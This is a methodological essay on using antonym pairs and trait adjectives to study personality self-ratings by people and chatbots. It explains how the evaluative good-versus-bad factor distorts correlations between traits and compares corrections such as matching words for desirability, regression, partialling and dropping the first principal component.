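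Kay calculated such correlations for the 27 pairs and found them positive for 48 percent of people in the open MTurk sample, compared with 1 percent and 0 percent in the samples from the other two platforms.

There is no single cut-off for how negative a correlation must be. Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *Careless responding detection revisited*, give ±0.60 as an example, following earlier work by Meade and Craig. They add that the pairs should ideally be identified from careful respondents' answers, which is difficult when the aim is to find out who those respondents are. The software manual by Yentes and Wilhelm (2023), *Procedures for Computing Indices of Careless Responding*, gives −0.60 as the default but uses 0.50 in its examples. The software can list all the correlations in order so researchers can choose their own limit. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health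 Problems Among University Students* used no fixed limit and took only the most negatively correlated pair, an item about feeling nervous or on edge and one about feeling relaxed. It treats answers as careless where the relationship between the two becomes neutral or positive.

A limit of −0.60 is too strict for choosing trait words. Kay chose 27 pairs to be plainly contradictory, but only 12 reached that limit in one of the two careful samples, and 8 in the other. Single adjectives may do worse, since even perfect opposites would correlate at only −0.62 if each word had a retest correlation of 0.62. The strict limit makes sense for detecting careless respondents, which takes only a few dependable pairs and doesn't require covering every trait.

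People who accept both words of a pair may be answering carefully. *Self-consistency in Bicultural Persons* used 14 pairs, such as "quiet" and "talkative" or "humble" and "proud", to measure how far people with two cultural backgrounds saw themselves as having contradictory traits. One of its scores is twice the lower of the two ratings, so ratings of 6 and 5 give 10, and ratings of 6 and 1 give 2. A chatbot that is brief when it writes code and chatty in conversation could also reasonably rate itself fairly high on both "quiet" and "talkative".

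### Do language models treat the words as opposites?

People interpret the negations of the two words in a pair differently. "He isn't generous" suggests he is rather stingy, but "he isn't stingy" is weaker evidence that he is generous. One explanation is that "not stingy" would be a roundabout way of saying "generous", so listeners assume the speaker meant something else. A low self-rating on "stingy" is therefore not quite the same as a claim to be generous.

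Hénot-Mortier tested whether language models make the same distinction. The models were GPT-2, XLNet, BERT and RoBERTa, along with versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All date from 2018 to 2020. Of the 107 adjective pairs, 48 had an antonym formed with a prefix, such as "kind" and "unkind", and 59 did not, such as "kind" and "mean".

One test compared texts such as "He is not kind. She too is mean" with "He is not mean. She too is kind". A model that makes the human distinction should give the second text a lower probability. GPT-2, XLNet and BERT did, but RoBERTa did not. But GPT-2's difference came mainly from the first adjective, which appears before there is anything to infer. GPT-2 gave unfavourable adjectives lower probabilities in general, and they are also less common in English. For BERT, much of the difference came from the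 word "she", which was the same in both texts.

In another test, the two specially trained models estimated how likely "He is mean" was to follow from "He is not kind", and the reverse. Both gave high probabilities in both directions. DeBERTa showed the human pattern, while RoBERTa showed the opposite. DeBERTa's estimates also varied with how common the adjectives were.

The last test compared the models' representations of each adjective and its negation. When these were plotted in two dimensions, plain adjectives formed one cluster and negated adjectives another, so "not kind" was not simply near "mean". Hénot-Mortier concludes that the models sometimes gave the right answers for superficial reasons.

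These models are much smaller than current chatbots, so the results can't show how a 2026 model handles opposites. Prama and colleagues report newer results in which Llama 4 gave contradictory self-ratings, but those ratings don't show whether the model misunderstood the words or rated itself unreliably.

Before the main study, a researcher can check whether the model understands a pair such as "generous" and "stingy". They tell the model that an invented person is not generous, ask it to rate that person on "stingy", and then repeat the test with the words swapped. If the model rates the invented person sensibly but rates itself highly on both words, the problem is more likely to be in its self-ratings than in its understanding of the pair.

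## Why a negative correlation may show only that one word is good and the other bad

Unrelated words such as "kind" and "lazy" can correlate as negatively as real opposites. In a small mathematical model that explains how, each rating is the sum of an evaluative part, which depends on praise and blame; one or more descriptive parts, which depend on conduct; and noise.

### Splitting a correlation into two parts

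The ratings first have to be standardized, so that every word's column has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The model for word i is then

z(i) = e(i)E + d(i,1)D(1) + d(i,2)D(2) + … + u(i)

- z(i) is a respondent's standardized rating on the word.
- E is the respondent's position on the evaluative axis. Respondents with a high E come across well overall.
- e(i) is the word's loading on that axis, usually positive for compliments and negative for insults.
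- D(1), D(2) and so on are the respondent's positions on descriptive dimensions such as warmth and boldness, and d(i,1), d(i,2) and so on are the word's loadings on them.
- u(i) is noise, along with anything that only this word measures.

Suppose that E and the descriptive dimensions each have a variance of 1, and that all the parts are uncorrelated. The correlation between words i and j is then

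r(i,j) = e(i)e(j) + Σ d(i,k)d(j,k)

where Σ means adding up the products for every descriptive dimension k. The noise drops out because the noise in one word is unrelated to anything in the other.

Here are some invented loadings for five words:

| Word | Evaluation | Warmth | Boldness |
|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| cruel | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 |
| lazy | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| bold | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
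| cautious | 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 |

The formula gives these correlations:

| Pair | Evaluative part | Descriptive part | Raw correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| kind, cruel | −0.64 | −0.16 | −0.80 |
| kind, lazy | −0.56 | 0 | −0.56 |
| bold, cautious | 0.16 | −0.36 | −0.20 |

A researcher who looks for opposites by raw correlation would choose "kind" and "lazy" before "bold" and "cautious", although only the second pair describes opposite conduct. "Bold" and "cautious" are both compliments, so evaluation pushes their ratings together and hides part of the opposition. If both had an evaluative loading of 0.6 instead of 0.4, their correlation would be zero. Even for "kind" and "cruel", which are real opposites, most of the correlation comes from evaluation. Evaluation can also make words with different meanings look like synonyms, as with "cruel" and "lazy", which correlate at 0.56 here.

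Self-flattery produces such correlations only if respondents differ in how much they flatter themselves. If they all did so equally, average ratings would rise for complimentary adjectives and fall for insulting ones, but the correlations would stay the same.

### The same words with different respondents

The size of the evaluative part therefore depends on who the respondents are. In *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, Peabody and Goldberg (1989) had 126 students rate themselves, a peer they liked and a peer they disliked on 57 bipolar scales. The average correlation among the 14 scales about friendliness and consideration for others was 0.29 when the researchers analysed liked and disliked peers separately, and 0.59 when they pooled the two groups. Pooling also raised the average correlation between these scales and four scales about emotional stability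 from 0.16 to 0.36, so calmness and kindness seemed much more closely related when the sample combined liked and disliked peers.

In the invented example, this can change the ranking. Suppose all the respondents are people the raters like, so that the variance of E falls from 1 to 0.25. The covariance of "kind" and "lazy" then falls from −0.56 to −0.14, and their variances fall to 0.52 and 0.63. Their correlation becomes −0.14/√(0.52 × 0.63), or about −0.24. The same calculation for "bold" and "cautious" gives −0.36, so the real opposites now rank above "kind" and "lazy".

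A study in which one model plays both saints and villains resembles the pooled sample, as do the ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. Both tend to show strong correlations between unrelated compliments, or between unrelated insults. A study of a few similar chatbots, each answering as itself, may not show these correlations.

### From Osgood to Peabody

The idea of a dominant evaluative axis owes much to the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues, who in the 1950s had people rate all kinds of concepts on scales such as good–bad, strong–weak and fast–slow. They kept finding three dimensions, which they called evaluation, potency and activity, and evaluation was usually the largest. Tzeng, in *A Quantitative Method for Separation of Semantic Subspaces*, found that these three also dominated ratings of personality, although four other dimensions, unrelated to these, also described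 people. Anderson and Sedikides describe a similar result in work on trait words, where evaluation came first and potency and activity merged into one dimension.

But a large evaluative dimension does not show that evaluation is what connects one trait with another in people's minds. Ordinary opposites such as "generous" and "stingy" can't settle this, because they differ in both conduct and praise. In 1967 Dean Peabody separated the two with sets of four words, such as this one:

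| | Tight with money | Free with money |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | thrifty | generous |
| Unfavourable | stingy | extravagant |

Peabody asked judges what they would infer about a person from a single trait, such as whether a thrifty person is more likely to be generous or stingy. "Generous" is a compliment, like "thrifty", but "stingy" describes more similar conduct. The judges mostly went by conduct, and Peabody concluded that psychologists had made too much of evaluation. Saucier, Ostendorf and Peabody (2001), in *The Non-Evaluative Circumplex of Personality Adjectives*, explain that analyses of many such sets repeatedly gave two descriptive dimensions, which are tight–loose, as in the table above, and assertive–unassertive, which runs from "bold" and "rash" to "cautious" and "timid".

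A set of four words also lets a researcher measure the evaluative and descriptive parts of a correlation. Suppose the words in the table have evaluative loadings of 0.4 or −0.4 and tightness loadings of 0.6 or −0.6. "Thrifty" then correlates at 0.20 with "stingy", −0.20 with "generous" and −0.52 with "extravagant". "Generous" and "extravagant" differ only in evaluation, so the evaluative part is half the gap between −0.20 and −0.52, or 0.16. "Stingy" and "extravagant" differ only in description, so the descriptive part is half the gap between 0.20 and −0.52, or 0.36.

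### The dispute over Peabody's result

Other psychologists, including Rosenberg and Olshan, and separately Felipe, soon published evidence relevant to this conclusion. Peabody (1970), in *Evaluative And Descriptive Aspects In Personality Perception*, re-examined the evidence and took a more moderate position. He concluded that evaluation and description matter about equally in the way many traits vary together. Description still matters more when judges infer one trait from another and the two words describe strongly related conduct. Its influence grows when judges combine several traits.

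Eight years later, Peabody answered another critic, de Boeck, who had found an evaluative factor in the trait-inference data. *In Search Of An Evaluative Factor* (Peabody, 1978) points out that de Boeck's factor was not the one that had clearly been the largest in earlier research.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of words. Peabody's method needs a word for each of the four cells, and many traits lack a word for at least one of them. For instance, it is hard to think of a common word that describes reliability as a fault. The 1967 study left such traits out, so it could show that people make descriptive inferences when evaluation and description conflict, but not how often the two conflict in an ordinary list of trait words.

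*Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences* (Peabody, 1984) added words for achievement and friendliness that the earlier study had omitted. Ten undergraduates made inferences from 120 traits to 55 bipolar scales. The factors of the 55 scales now mixed evaluation with description, but Peabody could rotate them into a general evaluative dimension and several descriptive ones. Rotation changes the axes used to describe the words, not the correlations between them.

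Peabody and Goldberg did the same with the three largest factors of their 57 scales, which correspond roughly to extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. They published the loadings on evaluation, tight–loose and assertive–unassertive, averaged over seven sets of data. Multiplying these loadings as in the formula gives the correlations that the three dimensions would produce:

| Pair of scales | Evaluative part | Descriptive part | Total |
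|---|---|---|---|
| kind–unkind, hard-working–lazy | 0.28 | −0.10 | 0.18 |
| bold–timid, cautious–rash | 0.05 | −0.35 | −0.30 |
| generous–stingy, thrifty–extravagant | 0.07 | −0.21 | −0.14 |

Since the kind and hard-working ends correlate at 0.18, the kind and lazy ends correlate at −0.18. That is slightly stronger than the −0.14 between the generous and thrifty ends, which describe opposite ways of handling money, but weaker than the −0.30 between the bold and cautious ends. The invented example therefore exaggerates the problem, but raw correlations can still rank an unrelated pair above a pair of real opposites.

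How much raters rely on evaluation also depends on how strongly they feel. In *Trait Attribution*, 157 British secondary school students chose two adjectives from a set of six relating to drug use. The sets separated evaluation from description, and both affected the choices. When the two conflicted, students with more extreme attitudes tended to ignore what the words described. People with strong feelings about chatbots may also ignore what the adjectives describe when rating them, so a study that uses human raters should ask them about their attitudes to AI.

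### Halo, a real general factor or word meaning?

The first factor in human trait ratings is often a contrast between good and bad. Psychologists have at least three explanations for this.

One explanation is a halo effect, in which a rater's overall opinion of someone affects the rating of every trait. In self-ratings, the halo is a form of self-flattery. Another is that personality has a real general factor, so that some people are in fact kinder, calmer, more sociable and harder-working than others. A third is the systematic distortion hypothesis, which here means that raters infer one favourable trait from another because both words are praise. All three could contribute to the same correlation.

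Agreement between independent raters is the best evidence for telling a halo from a real general factor. Suppose many people rate themselves on "kind", and a friend rates each of them on "lazy". With the invented loadings, the two sets of ratings will correlate at −0.56 if the two raters agree perfectly about each person's E. If E exists only in each rater's opinion, the correlation will be 0. An agreement of 0.2 on E would give −0.56 × 0.2, or about −0.11.

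Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues (2009), in *The nature and structure of correlations among Big Five ratings*, compared ratings from different raters in four analyses and found that the halo factor was mainly unique to each rater. In self-ratings, it correlated highly with an established measure of evaluative bias. It was also more closely related to self-esteem than to the Big Five, so Anusic and colleagues think it reflects people's sincere beliefs about themselves and not just how they fill in a form. Raters agreed moderately on two narrower factors, alpha and beta, so some of the overlap between traits may be real. Alpha combines agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, and beta combines extraversion and openness.

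Anusic and colleagues also found that the halo was stable when people rated themselves again after a short interval. Asking a chatbot the same questions again will not remove this bias either, and two sessions with the same model are not independent raters. A better test would compare the model's self-ratings with ratings of it by people who have used it, although these users can share a halo if the chatbot has a good reputation.

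Saucier and colleagues cite evidence that on evaluatively neutral scales, people's self-ratings agree with their peers' ratings as well as the peers' ratings agree with each other. This is not true of ordinary scales, which mix evaluation with description. The result suggests that people and their peers disagree mainly about how good the person is, and less about what the person does.

Schimmack, who helped develop the halo model, makes a stronger case in a 2019 post on Replication Index. He argues that a person's high position on the general factor exists only in that person's own view, and cites a 2006 study by DeYoung in which other raters did not share that view. He is a party to the dispute, but his analyses give a useful idea of how large the evaluative part is. In one large online sample, "considerate and kind" loaded 0.29 on evaluative bias and "lazy" loaded −0.45, so evaluation contributed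 only about −0.13 to their correlation. For "talkative" and "quiet", evaluation contributed −0.05 and extraversion −0.57, so real opposites are easy to find in data like these.

The effect is larger for whole scales than for single items because adding up items averages out much of the noise. In the same sample, four of the Big Five scales had evaluative loadings of about 0.4 in absolute value. Even if two of these traits were unrelated, evaluation alone would make their scales correlate at about 0.16 in absolute value. The observed correlations among all five scales ranged from 0.07 to 0.28 in absolute value, so evaluation could account for much of them.

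Items that belong to two traits can also make scales correlate. "Adventurous", for example, fits both extraversion and openness, so including it in an extraversion scale will make that scale correlate with openness. In *Higher Order Factors of Personality*, Ashton, Lee and colleagues (2009) found in three samples that a model with such blends fitted the data better than one with broader factors above the Big Five. They also found uncorrelated markers for six personality factors. Correlated scales are weak evidence for a general factor because the choice of items may have produced the correlations.

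Disagreement between raters can't rule out systematic distortion, since each rater may start from a different impression. Peabody and Goldberg also included four people's judgements of how similar trait words were in meaning, which didn't involve rating anyone. The same three large factors appeared, and they were stronger than in self-ratings. They accounted for 27 and 30 percent of the variance in two sets of self-ratings, 49 percent for the two more discriminating judges and 75 percent for the other two. This fits the idea that raters use a simplified picture of which traits go together, but it doesn't show where that picture came from.

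### A general factor in text

Researchers can use language models to test for an evaluative factor without collecting any ratings. In *The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language*, Van der Linden and colleagues (2025) used models to analyse how trait words from three well-known lexical studies are related in ordinary text. They looked for a general factor in each set of words and found one that ran from undesirable to desirable traits. It correlated at 0.86 with the general factor in Saucier and Goldberg's human ratings, and the result did not depend much on the prompts or the statistical method.

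A correlation of 0.86 means the two factors share about 74 percent of their variance. A researcher could therefore predict fairly well from text alone which words load highly on the human factor. Bouguettaya and Stuart also found broad, evaluative clusters of adjectives, which they suggest may reflect the same general factor.

This result makes it harder to use a large first factor as evidence that some respondents have better personalities than others, because a similar factor appears in text, where there are no respondents. But like the results of Cutler and Condon, it can't show whether the human factor comes from word meaning or from real differences that writers recorded. A chatbot could also have learned the evaluative axis from such text and be reproducing it in its self-ratings.

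### Evaluation in the answers of language models

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) reported an early sign that models' answers shift along this axis. The researchers gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches, varying the number of questions per batch. Each batch started a new session, so the model could not see its answers from earlier batches.

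With one question per batch, GPT-4's average scores were fairly close to the middle of the five-point scale. With 20, its scores on extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness rose by 0.73 to 0.96 points, and its neuroticism score fell by 0.85. The average shift was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. Between batches of one and ten questions, the shift was 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2.

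Salecha and colleagues think that the models inferred they were taking a personality test. Given five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that a single question came from a Big Five survey had about the same effect as asking five questions together. This supports their explanation, because it avoids the other changes that come with a longer batch, such as the model having to produce more numbers at once. Rewording the questions or changing their order made little difference. Reversing every item roughly halved the shift, so acquiescence may explain part of it but probably not all.

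These models are now old, and the sizes of the shifts may not apply to current ones. The experiment still shows how a study can create correlations by accident. Suppose a researcher varies the prompt to get many rows of ratings from one model, and some prompts make it more obvious that the questions are a test. In those rows, the model will rate itself higher on all the favourable traits and lower on neuroticism. The traits will then correlate across rows even though the same model produced every row.

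In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) studied differences between models on a much larger scale. They first checked whether the items in five Big Five questionnaires made sense for language models. The original items did not make enough sense, but adapted items could. They then gave the most suitable questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families.

Four of the Big Five traits correlated with each other at 0.92 or more, which made them practically a single trait. If one evaluative axis produced these correlations, each of the four scales would load on it at about 0.96, since 0.96 squared is 0.92. Hardly any variance would be left to distinguish conscientiousness from, say, agreeableness. Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained to follow instructions. The training seemed to shift scores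 towards socially desirable traits, which fits an evaluative explanation.

But differences between models made up only 3 percent of the total variance in scores. A correlation can be close to 1 even when the differences behind it are small, and a minority of unusual models can produce it. Suppose 200 models average 4.2 on every favourable scale, while 44 weaker ones answer almost at random and average 3.0. If the scales vary independently within each group, with a standard deviation of 0.1, any two of them still correlate at about 0.96 across all 244 models. The common factor here is the ability to answer like a trained assistant, and the better models need not differ at all in how much they flatter themselves.

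Researchers can check for this by calculating the correlations separately for base models, instruction-trained models and models that answer inconsistently. If the four traits are still strongly correlated within each group, the explanation has to be something that varies among otherwise similar models.

### What a single correlation leaves open

The model predicts a correlation of −0.56 between "kind" and "lazy" if their evaluative loadings are 0.8 and −0.7. It predicts the same correlation if both evaluative loadings are zero and the words have those loadings on a descriptive dimension instead, such as doing one's share. Someone who leaves the washing-up to others is arguably both lazy and unkind.

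The published loadings have the same problem. Peabody and Goldberg's three factors had no separate evaluative dimension before rotation, yet multiplying the unrotated loadings for "kind–unkind" and "hard-working–lazy" also gives 0.18. An evaluative axis is one good way to describe the correlations, but the correlations alone can't show that it is the right one.

The assumption that the parts are uncorrelated may also be wrong. If warm respondents tend to come across well, E and warmth will correlate. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, the invented values for "kind" and "lazy" add −0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about −0.08, bringing the total to −0.64. This amount comes from evaluation and description together, so a researcher can't assign it to either one.

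There may also be more than one kind of praise. *The evaluative face of a descriptive model* compares Peabody's dimensions with a model that has two evaluative dimensions, communion and agency. Communion roughly means being good to others, and agency means being capable. If "kind" belonged only to communion and "lazy" only to agency, and the two dimensions were uncorrelated, the words would not correlate. Saucier and colleagues note that researchers can always combine two evaluative dimensions into one general dimension and a descriptive contrast between them. The single axis is therefore a legitimate summary, but it may hide a difference that matters for chatbots. A model could rate itself as very capable but not especially kind.

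Testing more words can help show which explanation is more likely. If "kind" and "lazy" correlate negatively because one is good and the other bad, then "kind" should also correlate negatively with other unrelated insults, such as "messy" and "gullible", and more strongly with harsher ones. If it correlates with "lazy" but not with the other insults, a specific connection between kindness and effort is more likely.

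## Removing social desirability from the word set

Researchers can reduce the evaluative part of trait ratings when they choose the words, or correct for it afterward. Most of these methods start with a desirability value for each adjective.

### Where desirability values come from

Norman Anderson published the best-known English likableness ratings in 1968. A hundred judges rated how much they would like a person with each of 555 traits, on a scale from 0 to 6. Wright (1998) reproduces the list in *555 Anderson personality trait words*. It begins with "sincere" at 573 (an average of 5.73) and includes "honest" at 555. Likableness isn't quite the same as desirability, but Bellezza, Greenwald and Banaji (1986) note that ratings of words on goodness, pleasantness, likability and desirability are highly correlated.

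Likability ratings for individual words can go out of date. Chandler (2018), in *Likeableness and meaningfulness ratings of 555 (+487) person-descriptive words*, collected new ratings of Anderson's words. The new ratings correlated highly with the old ones, but a large proportion of the words had become significantly more or less likable. Old ratings are therefore good enough for ranking a whole list, but not for deciding whether two particular words are equally flattering.

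Britz and colleagues published newer norms for 500 English trait adjectives. About 200 American adults rated how desirable society considers each trait, on a scale from −3 to 3. They disagreed most about words with averages near the middle, so an average of zero may mean that some people consider the trait desirable and others consider it undesirable. Ratings also depend on the question. "Eccentric" and "introverted" scored slightly negative for desirability to society, but slightly positive when other raters said how they felt about the words.

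A language model can estimate the social desirability of words that people haven't rated. Hommel (2023), in *Expanding the methodological toolbox*, trained one on human ratings from 14 studies, with each adjective placed in a sentence such as "A person is gullible". For 521 adjectives and statements outside the training set, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.80 with human ratings. A version that measured only positive tone reached 0.66, so desirability involves more than tone.

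General chatbots now seem to manage without special training. Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 100 adjectives, drawn at random from the 500, ten times each. The average ratings of both models correlated at 0.95 with the human norms, as GPT-4o's did for German words. (The norms were already public when the companies trained these models, so some of the agreement could be recall.)

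A correlation of 0.95 still leaves a typical error of about 31 percent of the standard deviation of the human norms, or roughly 0.5 points on the scale from −3 to 3. If the errors are independent, two words that a model rates as equally desirable will typically differ by about 0.7 points in the human norms. Human norms are therefore better for matching words when they are available, but machine ratings are useful for filling gaps, such as "sycophantic".

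### Desirable in a person or in an assistant?

All these desirability values are for traits in people. "Independent" and "ambitious" are compliments for an adult, but a company may not want its chatbot to be either. "Obedient" is weak praise for an adult, but some users would consider it a basic requirement for software.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, every model rejected a deferential description of itself. Average deference scores ranged from 1.01 to 1.98, and the models differed less on this trait than on any other. We would expect this if the models were describing themselves as admirable people, but also if they had learned that a good assistant doesn't give in to its users too easily. We can't tell from this result which standard they were following.

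The simplest solution is to ask judges to rate how desirable each word is twice, once for an adult and once for an AI assistant. If the two ratings agree, the researcher can use either. If they differ, as they probably would for "independent", it is safer to try each correction with both ratings and see whether the conclusions change.

### Choosing words so that evaluation cancels out

In the crude formula from the beginning, a rating is the true fit plus the respondent's tendency to flatter itself multiplied by the word's desirability value. Subtracting the rating of one word from that of another gives

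difference in ratings = difference in true fit + tendency × (difference in desirability values)

Self-flattery doesn't change the difference between a respondent's ratings of two words if the words are equally desirable. Suppose desirability runs from −3 to 3 and self-flattery shifts each rating by 0.5 times the word's desirability. If "bold" and "cautious" both have a desirability of 2, self-flattery raises both ratings by 1 and their difference stays the same. If "kind" has a desirability of 3 and "cruel" −3, self-flattery adds 3 points to the difference.

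Matching corrects the difference between the two ratings for self-flattery, but self-flattery still raises the correlation between them. A researcher with matched pairs should therefore either analyse the differences or add one of the statistical corrections below.

Many studies use pairs of traits that aren't matched for desirability. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models (2026)* has models score speakers of two English dialects on six pairs of traits, including politeness and rudeness, and determination and laziness. To check that the scores are consistent, it tests whether the good and bad traits in each pair correlate negatively. A model that judged speakers only as good or bad would also pass this test.

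Peabody's sets of four are useful here because they give two separate scores:

tightness = (thrifty + stingy − generous − extravagant) / 2

evaluation = (thrifty + generous − stingy − extravagant) / 2

A respondent that rates both compliments 6 and both insults 2 scores 0 for tightness and 4 for evaluation. One that is careful with money and doesn't flatter itself might rate "thrifty" and "stingy" 5 and the other two words 3, which gives 2 for tightness and 0 for evaluation. Desirability cancels out of the tightness score exactly only if the two compliments are equally desirable and the two insults are equally undesirable. Even an imperfect set is more informative than "thrifty" and "extravagant" alone.

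### A circle of evaluatively neutral scales

Complete sets of four are hard to find, but whole groups of words can be balanced more loosely. Saucier and colleagues started from 435 English and 430 German adjectives and removed evaluation statistically. In English, the two main dimensions that remained fitted Peabody's tight–loose and assertive–unassertive. In German, they lay at about 45 degrees to Peabody's, so one ran from assertive and loose to unassertive and tight. The researchers placed both pairs of dimensions on a single circle with eight positions and called it the non-evaluative circumplex.

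They then built an English scale for each position. They chose words that were closely related to the position and added others until the average desirability was close to 5, the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 9. The eight scales have 84 adjectives in total. These are some of the words for the four main positions, from most to least desirable:

| Position | Examples |
|---|---|
| Assertive | forceful, bold, demanding, manipulative |
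| Unassertive | modest, humble, meek, submissive |
| Tight | thorough, thrifty, strict, cold |
| Loose | affectionate, playful, impractical, disorganized |

The individual words are not neutral, but each scale balances favourable words with unfavourable ones. The scales' average desirability ratings ranged from 5.04 to 5.27, whereas ordinary Big Five scales usually average between 6 and 8 at the favourable end and between 2 and 4 at the unfavourable end. Scales on opposite sides of the circle still correlated at about −0.6 to −0.7. Because neither side is more flattering, this is good evidence that they describe opposite conduct.

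Some evaluative content remained in the scales. Saucier and colleagues measured each person's socially desirable responding by correlating their ratings with the words' desirability values. No single scale correlated with this measure above 0.15, but all eight together predicted it with a multiple correlation of 0.34. The circle also covers intellect and imagination poorly, although these matter for chatbots. Several of its words, such as "flirtatious" and "sensual", suit chatbots badly, and a researcher who removes them has to balance the scales again.

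### Correcting each respondent's ratings

Saucier and colleagues removed evaluation from the ratings with a separate regression for each respondent. For respondent n and word i, the model is

x(n,i) = a(n) + b(n)s(i) + residual(n,i)

Here x(n,i) is the rating and s(i) is the word's desirability value. The slope b(n) measures how much the respondent's ratings rise with each extra point of desirability:

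b(n) = Σ (s(i) − mean s)(x(n,i) − mean x(n)) / Σ (s(i) − mean s)²

The sums run over all the words, and a(n) is the rating the model predicts for a desirability value of zero. The researcher keeps the residuals and analyses them in place of the ratings. For one invented respondent, the slope is 30/42, or about 0.71:

| | kind | cruel | lazy | bold | cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirability value (1–9) | 8 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
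| Rating (1–7) | 6 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Predicted rating | 6.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Residual | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

Desirability explains most of these ratings. What is left is mainly that the respondent rates itself as bolder than it is cautious.

The residuals can mislead when the desirability values don't match the standards the chatbot follows. Suppose a chatbot follows the standards for assistants and rates itself 4 on "independent", which has a desirability value of 8 for people. With the same slope, the predicted rating is 6.1, so the residual is −2.1. The chatbot then looks strikingly dependent, although social desirability may have influenced this rating as much as any other.

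### Partialling out an evaluative score

Another method gives each respondent a single evaluative score, S, and removes whatever each word shares with it. The residual correlation between words i and j is

r(i,j | S) = (r(i,j) − r(i,S)r(j,S)) / √((1 − r(i,S)²)(1 − r(j,S)²))

If S measures the evaluative axis perfectly, r(i,S) is simply the word's evaluative loading. In the earlier example, "kind" had a loading of 0.8, "cruel" −0.8, "lazy" −0.7, and "bold" and "cautious" 0.4 each. The corrected values are:

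| Pair | Raw correlation | Calculation | Residual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| kind, cruel | −0.80 | −0.16/0.36 | −0.44 |
| kind, lazy | −0.56 | 0/0.43 | 0 |
| bold, cautious | −0.20 | −0.36/0.84 | −0.43 |

The two real oppositions are now almost equal, and the false one has disappeared. But evaluation accounted for 64 percent of the variance of "kind" and "cruel", so dividing by the remaining variance turns a small covariance of −0.16 into a fairly large correlation. The covariance of "bold" and "cautious" is more than twice as large. This is one reason Saucier and colleagues analysed covariances rather than correlations after their correction.

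No evaluative score is perfect in practice. Even if S correlated at 0.9 with the evaluative axis, which would be very good, "kind" and "lazy" would still have a residual correlation of about −0.20. So a small negative correlation after partialling is weak evidence that two traits are really opposed.

The score should come from words outside the analysis, such as the purely evaluative "wonderful" and "evil". If "kind" is part of the score, partialling out the score also removes some of what is specific to "kind".

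Correcting for social desirability can also leave too little to analyse. This could happen with the four Big Five traits that were almost indistinguishable in Zierahn and colleagues' data.

### Dropping the first principal component

Researchers without desirability values or a separate score can treat the first principal component as the evaluative axis and subtract it:

corrected z(n,i) = z(n,i) − c(n)l(i)

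Here c(n) is the respondent's standardized score on the component and l(i) is the word's loading on it. This often works roughly, since in the four sets of ratings that Saucier and colleagues analysed, the words' loadings on the first unrotated factor had correlations between 0.93 and 0.97 with their desirability values. But they call the first factor an imprecise stand-in for evaluation because it tends to include some descriptive content.

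In models' answers, the first component can reflect more than social desirability. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses (2026)* had people rate questionnaire items on several properties and used the ratings to predict how strongly each item was related to the first component. Together, the properties explained only 22 percent of the variance. Social desirability was the strongest predictor (standardized weight −0.41), but whether the item was about inner life also mattered (0.23). Dropping this component would therefore also remove differences in how far models claim to have inner experiences.

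### When the corrections disagree

The three corrections make different assumptions. Regressing each respondent's ratings assumes that evaluation affects every word in proportion to its desirability value. Partialling estimates from the data how strongly evaluation affects each word, but needs a good evaluative score. Dropping the first component assumes that the largest difference between respondents is evaluative.

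All three can be applied to the invented example. For the regression, suppose that the desirability values are exactly proportional to the evaluative loadings. In a very large sample, the correlations would be:

| Pair | Raw | Evaluative score partialled out | Each respondent's ratings regressed | First component dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind, cruel | −0.80 | −0.44 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| kind, lazy | −0.56 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
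| bold, cautious | −0.20 | −0.43 | −0.74 | −0.49 |

Dropping the first component, which accounts for 52 percent of the variance, removes the opposition between "kind" and "cruel" entirely. The two words differ in both evaluation and warmth, so the component includes warmth as well. Dropping it also removes too much from "kind" and "lazy", which then look like near-synonyms. A longer list won't necessarily solve this, because warmth will still be part of the first component if half the words are about warmth.

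The regression goes wrong mainly because five words are too few. It removes the average and the slope from each row, which leaves little information when a row has only five ratings. With 60 words, the distortion is usually small.

Partialling gives the right answers here only because the example's evaluative score is perfect. With a real list of 60 words, it is sensible to use both partialling and regression, and to trust the oppositions that appear with both. Dropping the first component is best used only as a rough check.

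### Negative correlations that the correction creates

Some corrections produce negative correlations even between unrelated words. The simplest example is centring, which subtracts each respondent's average from its ratings. The regression above does this automatically.

After centring, every row adds up to zero, so a respondent with a high value on one word must have lower values on others. Suppose there are J words, each with a variance of v after centring, and the average covariance between two words is c. The sum of the words never varies, so its variance is zero:

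Jv + J(J − 1)c = 0

Dividing c by v gives the average correlation, which has to be −1/(J − 1). This is −0.25 for five words, about −0.02 for 60, and −0.002 for 435. Some pairs can still correlate positively, but then other pairs have to be more negative. The same problem affects any scores with a fixed total, such as five trait scores from a test in which every respondent divides the same number of points among the traits. Okada and colleagues warn that such scores create false dependencies between traits.

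Shuffled data show how large the effect is for a particular list:

1. Shuffle each word's ratings among the respondents, separately for every word. This keeps each word's average and spread but removes any real relation between words.
2. Apply exactly the same correction as to the real data.
3. Calculate the correlation for each pair of words.
4. Repeat this about a thousand times and compare the real result for each pair with the range from the shuffled data.

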